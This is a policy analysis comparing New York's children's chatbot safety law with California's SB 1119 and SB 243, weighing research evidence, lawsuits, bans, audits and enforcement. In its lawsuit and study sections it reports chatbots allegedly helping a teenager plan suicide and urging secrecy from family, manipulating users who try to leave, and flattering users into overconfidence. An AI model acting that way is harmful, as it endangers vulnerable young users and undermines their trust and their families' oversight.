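The report says plainly that lonely children may be turning to AI, or that AI may be crowding out healthier ways of coping. A survey taken once cannot show which is happening. It also covered AI of every kind, including search summaries, so a child who uses AI daily may be using it mostly for homework.

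Following the same people over time can give better evidence of cause and effect. Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more mental health problems at first were more dependent on AI later, but dependence on AI did not predict later mental health problems. That supports the explanation that mental health problems lead to dependence on AI, rather than the reverse, though two surveys in China can't show how years with a simulated romantic partner would affect American adolescents.

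The best experiment on ordinary chatbot use involved adults. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to personal or impersonal topics. People who chose to use it more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, but because the amount of use was their choice, this finding, like the survey, can't establish that heavier use was the cause. The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. For example, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

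Other studies found benefits. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey is weaker evidence because it relies on self-reports from people who had kept using the app.

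In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, symptoms fell by about half over four weeks among adults with depression, much more than in a waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) found that human supervision mattered. It rated the popular therapy app Wysa unacceptable, but with two school apps, Alongside and Sonar, a trained person was on the phone with a guardian within 15 minutes of a simulated crisis.

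Article 48 has no exemption for supervised therapy. A chatbot that remembers a user's low mood from last week and asks about it would break clause (f) and probably clause (e), even if clinicians supervised it. New York could lose some of the safer products that Common Sense Media recommends as a model.

Two sets of experiments do support particular bans. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that more than a third of 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps drew a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these replies made adults stay much longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Myra Cheng and her colleagues had more than 1,600 people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right, less willing to make up, and more trusting of the chatbot. Children might well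 be more susceptible than adults, but neither set of experiments included them.

OpenAI accepts part of the case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called emotional overreliance "a really common thing" among young people, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI now stops the teenage version of its chatbot from claiming feelings or consciousness. Its head of child development said her team had identified "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot. "Hypothetical" is the right word, because both OpenAI and New York are acting on a plausible mechanism that no one has yet measured in teenagers.

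### Adam Raine and the other lawsuits

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that he began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning, and offered to help him write a note. In their complaint, they count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, which is about six times as many, though Gioino gives the ratio as twelve.

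OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. It also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

Hoodline (2026) reported that his mother, Maria Raine, campaigned for the New York bill on television. According to BKReader, she and her husband said after the signing that Adam "would still be here with us today" if not for his relationship with the chatbot. They may be right, but their claim is about what would have happened without the chatbot, and a court would have to weigh it against OpenAI's account of his earlier history. On the day of the signing, Gioino still described the family's claims as allegations and reported no ruling on them.

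Both sides' accounts can be partly true. A chatbot could refer a boy to a crisis line a hundred times and still help him plan suicide in other replies. If the quoted messages are accurate, they show ChatGPT giving a 16-year-old the kind of help that clause (i) forbids, whatever a jury decides about the cause of his death. Fox News reported that OpenAI has since changed its systems and says it now checks conversations in real time.

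The best-known case about a companion app, the suit over the death of the 14-year-old in Florida, has not produced a finding on cause either. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026.

The fact sheet for New York's legislators also cited seven other suits against OpenAI. Six concern adults, including two 48-year-old men. Those six may show that ChatGPT can feed delusions, but they are odd evidence for a law that lets adults use the same features once they prove their age.

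At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Gioino. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it presses teenagers for personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI said it had already built protections for children and would keep improving the model. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

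### Which banned features have evidence behind them?

In the table, "direct" means that testers using teenage accounts or personas drew out replies that are dangerous in themselves. "Indirect" means that the evidence comes from adults, from correlations or from tests that did not isolate the feature.

| Feature | Evidence of harm | Products it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Promoting suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse | Direct | Both companion apps and general-purpose chatbots |
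| (l) Sexual content | Direct | Companion apps |
| (j) Encouraging secrecy or isolation | Direct for isolation, from one small study; only allegations for secrecy | Therapy and companion apps; the allegations concern ChatGPT |
| (d) Flattery | Indirect, from experiments on adults | General-purpose chatbots |
| (c) Emotional appeals | Indirect, from experiments on adults | Companion apps |
| (a), (b), (g) Posing as a human or a friend | Indirect and mixed, with some benefits for lonely adults | Companion apps |
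| (k) Putting engagement above safeguards | Indirect: safeguards weakened in long conversations, but the tests did not show why | General-purpose chatbots |
| (c) Personal opinions | Little | Neither |
| (e) Uninvited questions about feelings | Little | Neither |
| (f) Memory of personal matters | Little | Neither |

Clause (h) is missing because there is nothing to assess until the attorney general names a feature.

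On clause (e), research on suicide prevention gives a reason to doubt that a question about a child's feelings is unsafe in itself. This research has generally found that asking people whether they are thinking of suicide does not make them more likely to think of it. However, humans asked those questions, and a chatbot may ask badly or fail to respond properly to the answer.

In its 2025 test, Common Sense Media argued against chatbot memory on the grounds that a chatbot that recalls a child's secrets will seem to know her. The worry is reasonable, but the same test found that ChatGPT gave better advice when it used the information it had about the user, including that she was a teenager.

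The fact sheet's claim that general-purpose chatbots "can produce the same types of harm" as companions therefore holds for dangerous advice. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a Virginia state review, rejects the distinction between general-purpose chatbots and companions, because the risks come from the underlying models and design features, whatever the product is called. That is a good argument for covering ChatGPT when a teenager uses it as a companion. But the evidence on attachment comes mostly from products designed to create it, and is of little use for judging the risk to a pupil who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay and gets a friendly answer.

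## Is it the strongest children's AI safety law in the United States?

New York's law sets stricter limits on how a chatbot may talk to a child than its main rival, a California law signed seven weeks earlier. The California law does more in most other respects. It makes companies assess risks before they release a chatbot, gives parents control over several settings and lets harmed children sue. Steyer's claim is fair if "strongest" means the toughest bans, but most people would expect the word to cover enforcement and testing too.

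### The rival claims

Californians were using the word "strongest" before New York's bill had passed. In April, while California's bills were still moving through committees, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks published *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026). The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, issued when the final California bill passed, used "most comprehensive" instead.

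Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September. LaCasse links to an announcement in which Newsom's office claimed "the strongest child safety chatbot and social media laws in the nation". That claim covers a package, so it doesn't directly contradict Steyer's claim about one law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package had 13 bills. DanvilleSanRamon reported that one of them puts a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16.

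California's chatbot law is SB 1119 (chapter 190 of the state's 2026 statutes), known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. LaCasse calls it SB 3001, but that is the number of Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act. The bill record and text published by CalMatters (2026) confirm that the California law is SB 1119.

Common Sense Media supported California's law as well. In 2025 it sponsored an earlier bill, AB 1064, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). In California a sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. AB 1064 would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

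The group had a smaller formal role in SB 1119. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the bill as "author-sponsored", meaning that the legislators put it forward themselves. Children's groups supported it, and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it. In March, Steyer praised the legislators for "doing what the industry has refused to do", in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). On 27 May, he said that SB 1119 and its companion bill "go after the design" of chatbots, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). Nine days later, he called New York's bill "nation-leading".

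So Steyer knew the rival well and had no obvious reason to disparage it, which makes his preference for New York's law a little more informative. But his group had spent more than a year working on that law.

OpenAI endorsed California's law, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. An endorsement from a regulated company may mean the law is easy to comply with, or only that the company prefers it to something worse.

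### The laws side by side

SB 243, in the last column, is the California law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026.

| | New York's law | California's SB 1119 | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Generative chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive replies | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Same as SB 1119 |
| Age limit | Under 18 | Under 18, with looser memory rules from 16 | Extra rules for under-18s; basic duties cover everyone |
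| Behaviour | Twelve features banned outright | "Reasonable measures" against fourteen kinds of behaviour | Suicide protocol for everyone; reasonable measures against sexual content for minors |
| Age checks | Check, or treat the user as a child | Check, or treat the user as a child | None; extra rules cover only known minors |
| Testing and audits | None | Risk assessment before release; audits from 2029 | None |
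| Parental controls | None | Time limits, memory and notifications | None |
| Money at stake | Penalty of up to $25,000 per violation | Penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| Who may sue | Attorney general | Attorney general, local prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Injured people |
| Main start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

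Many other states require less. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that many state chatbot laws apply their protections for minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado's 2026 law is stricter on this point because it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Utah's 2025 law covers only mental health chatbots, which it regulates mainly through disclosure rules and limits on what companies do with users' data.

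LaCasse counted 12 states with some form of consumer chatbot safety law as of July. The laws signed in California and New York in the autumn did not raise that number, because both states were already on the list. The total is now higher only if another state has passed its first such law since July.

States have acted without a federal law, but some proposals in Congress are stricter than New York's law on particular points. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors at all. As introduced, it applied to chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction, a narrower group than New York regulates. The KIDS Act, the House package that would stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, covers only a small part of New York's list.

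### New York covers more products

California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because a product can qualify even if it wasn't designed as a companion. In their reading, though, the chatbot must be able to recall past interactions.

A homework chatbot with no memory between sessions would therefore probably fall outside California's law, while New York's would still cover it. Unlike New York, California also exempts stand-alone voice assistants and some bots in video games.

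The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* found some uncertainty in the same definition when SB 243 introduced it. For example, a company may be unable to tell whether a customer's repeated exchanges with a chatbot amount to a "sustained" relationship. New York avoids that question, but in doing so it regulates many products that are clearly not companions.

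Companies also benefit from a narrow definition. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. New York's definition leaves little room for such exemptions, because nearly every modern chatbot adapts its replies to what the user types.

### Where the bans differ

A company could test its chatbot carefully and train it not to claim feelings, and the chatbot might still tell one 14-year-old "I missed you". The company would probably have complied with California's law, because it took reasonable measures. It may have broken New York's, depending on whether a court treats one reply as a design feature.

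If another company does no testing and its chatbot happens to behave well, it has not broken New York's law. It has still violated California's, which requires a risk assessment even if nothing goes wrong.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum drew much the same contrast for LaCasse. She described California's approach as a governance framework that combines bans on emotional manipulation with safety assessments, testing, audits and parental controls. She said New York's approach rests on twelve categorical prohibitions.

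The lists overlap a good deal. Both states act against chatbots that claim to be human or to have emotions, encourage self-harm, discourage a child from seeking help or encourage a child to hide conversations. New York goes further in four places:

- It bans personal opinions and emotional appeals, which California's list does not mention as such.
- It bans uninvited questions about the user's emotions.
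- It bans all flattery, while California targets praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". "Great question!" is much safer in Los Angeles than in Buffalo.
- It covers output that *facilitates* suicide or self-harm, while the matching item in California covers only *encouraging* it.

The last difference matters most. A chatbot can give a suicidal teenager dangerous information without encouraging him to use it. New York's clause plainly covers that, while a prosecutor in California would have to rely on other parts of the law, such as the duty to reduce foreseeable risks of physical harm.

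The other three differences support New York's claim less. The evidence that flattery harms children is indirect, and there is little evidence that opinions or questions about feelings harm them, so stricter bans on these may not protect anyone.

California's list also has items that New York's lacks. It covers chatbots that encourage a child to hurt other people, an item New York's legislators removed from their bill, and chatbots that try to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless the product is a regulated medical device. A chatbot also may not press a child to spend money to maintain a relationship with it, or discourage the child from taking a break. California expressly lets chatbots give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so a company has less reason to make its chatbot ignore a boy who writes that nobody sat with him at lunch.

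California also bars companies from selling personal information they collect from children through a chatbot, and from using what a child says in a chat to target ads to that child. New York's law restricts only the data that companies collect to check ages.

### Memory and parents

Both laws limit what a chatbot may remember about a child, and neither is stricter throughout.

California requires companies to turn off "persistent conversational memory" by default for users under 16. This covers any use of earlier conversations, so it goes beyond New York's ban on using personal matters. But the law exempts user preferences, including "educational settings", and information needed for the child's safety. A chatbot could remember a peanut allergy, and probably that a girl with dyslexia wants short sentences. A parent can turn on the rest of the memory.

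For 16- and 17-year-olds, companies may provide memory by default if they add safeguards, such as controls that stop memory from bringing back conversations on risky topics. New York applies one rule to all minors, which parents cannot relax.

California also sets time limits. By default, a child can use a chatbot for no more than an hour in one session and two hours a day across all of a company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits. Companies must also let parents block access completely for a child under 16. These rules could interrupt a pupil revising for an exam, so a complaint that child-safety laws restrict learning tools applies to California as well.

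Under the text that CalMatters published, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either tell a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line. If it chooses the crisis line, the parent may not be told. If the company later learns that the child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Lecher describes a stricter rule, reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

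Even so, California's law addresses the missing parental alerts that Common Sense Media found when it tested ChatGPT for Teens, and New York's new law does not. On this point, the group's own research supports California's law more than the New York law it called the strongest.

### Age checks

In both states, the basic rule is that an operator must find out who is an adult or treat everyone as a child, but the consequences for adults differ. If a company in California doesn't check ages, the default limits apply to all its users until it actually knows that they are adults. An unchecked 40-year-old would therefore get two hours a day in California, while in New York he would have no time limit but the chatbot would not be allowed to flatter him.

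California's check is easier for a minor to get around, at least on a phone. Under a 2025 act, the person setting up an account simply states the user's age, and the operating system must pass an age bracket to the developer of each app. A 15-year-old who gave her phone an adult's birth date would look like an adult to every chatbot app on it. New York's fallback rules don't let a company rely on a user's own statement that he is an adult.

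That weakness may not last, because another of the September laws revises California's age-checking requirements, according to DanvilleSanRamon. It also matters less for chatbots used through a web browser, where companies will have to follow rules the state attorney general proposed in May. Those rules reject self-declaration and allow methods such as facial analysis and government identification.

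### Audits

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text that Hochul signed, does not require a company to test its chatbot, publish a safety policy or let an outsider inspect its work.

In California, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must explain how the company tested for physical, financial, psychological and privacy harms, and the company must take reasonable steps against any risk it finds. It must also publish a policy describing how the chatbot protects children.

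An independent auditor then checks whether the company has followed the law. For existing chatbots, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, with another due every two years after that. The company sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general may demand the full report only "for cause".

California's audit requirement is an advantage over New York's law, but it takes effect slowly. Companies with revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032, so a small companion app could run for five years without one. Lawmakers also weakened the requirement from the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in the spring, which called for annual audits.

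### Who can sue, and for how much?

New York's bill originally had stronger remedies than California's law has now. Under the January version, anyone injured by a violation could sue the chatbot's provider or developer for compensation and punitive damages. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume that the chatbot had caused or contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise.

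That presumption would have helped families a great deal, because causation is very hard to prove when a teenager was already suicidal. In the Raine case, the two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Under the January print, if a family could show encouragement in the chat logs, the court would have started by presuming causation.

Under the signed law, only the attorney general can sue. The Business Council had asked for private suits to be removed, so business opposition is a plausible explanation, but the versions of the bill don't give the reason for the change. The sponsors may also have given up private suits for other reasons, such as winning votes or avoiding a veto.

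A New York family can still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law and might cite a violation of the new law as evidence, but it would have to prove causation as usual.

California's law gives a child who suffers actual harm the right to sue, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The family can recover its actual losses and legal fees. Before the final votes, lawmakers removed punitive damages from the bill, along with a general duty on companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly contacted Newsom with concerns about the bill's scope.

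New York has higher penalties than California. If a chatbot broke the law with 1,000 children and a court in each state counted one violation per child, the maximum would be $25 million in New York. In California it would be $5 million if the company was negligent and $15 million if it acted intentionally. New York's attorney general doesn't have to prove negligence or intent, and can also seek the destruction of algorithms.

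But only one office can bring cases in New York. California also lets district attorneys and some city attorneys sue, so a case there doesn't depend on one official's priorities.

### The first half of 2027

New York's claim is strongest between January and July, when its bans will be in force but most of California's new rules will not. California's age-check duty appears to start on 1 January too, but its rules on chatbot behaviour, parental controls and crisis protocols start on 1 July.

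California may have weaker protection for minors in those six months than it has today. SB 243 requires companies to tell known minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. SB 1119 repeals those provisions and sets no delayed date for the repeal, so on a literal reading the old rules end in January, six months before their replacements take effect in July.

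Some of SB 243 remains in force throughout. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that companies must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content regardless of the user's age, and must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human.

### Would anyone notice a violation?

Strict bans protect children only if companies follow them, and companies are more likely to follow them if they expect someone to notice violations. If a chatbot had 100,000 conversations a day with New York teenagers and gave a forbidden reply in one of every 10,000, it would give ten such replies a day. Most of the teenagers wouldn't know that the reply was unlawful, and their parents wouldn't see it. A child who enjoys hearing that a chatbot missed her is unlikely to report it on the attorney general's website.

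The attorney general could look for violations by posing as a teenager, as Common Sense Media's testers did. This works well for finding replies that are easy to provoke, but badly for finding rare ones or behaviour that develops over weeks of conversation. The law does not require companies to hand over test results that would help detect these.

California's audits should reveal some of these problems, but an auditor mainly checks whether a company has adopted suitable policies and followed them. A company could pass and still have a chatbot that sometimes gives a child dangerous advice. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, although the law forbids making payment depend on the result.

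New York could close part of this gap without a new law. The attorney general can make rules needed to enforce the bans, and a rule requiring companies to keep records of their safety tests would be fairly easy to defend. Requiring independent audits would be a bigger step, and a company could argue that only the legislature can do that.
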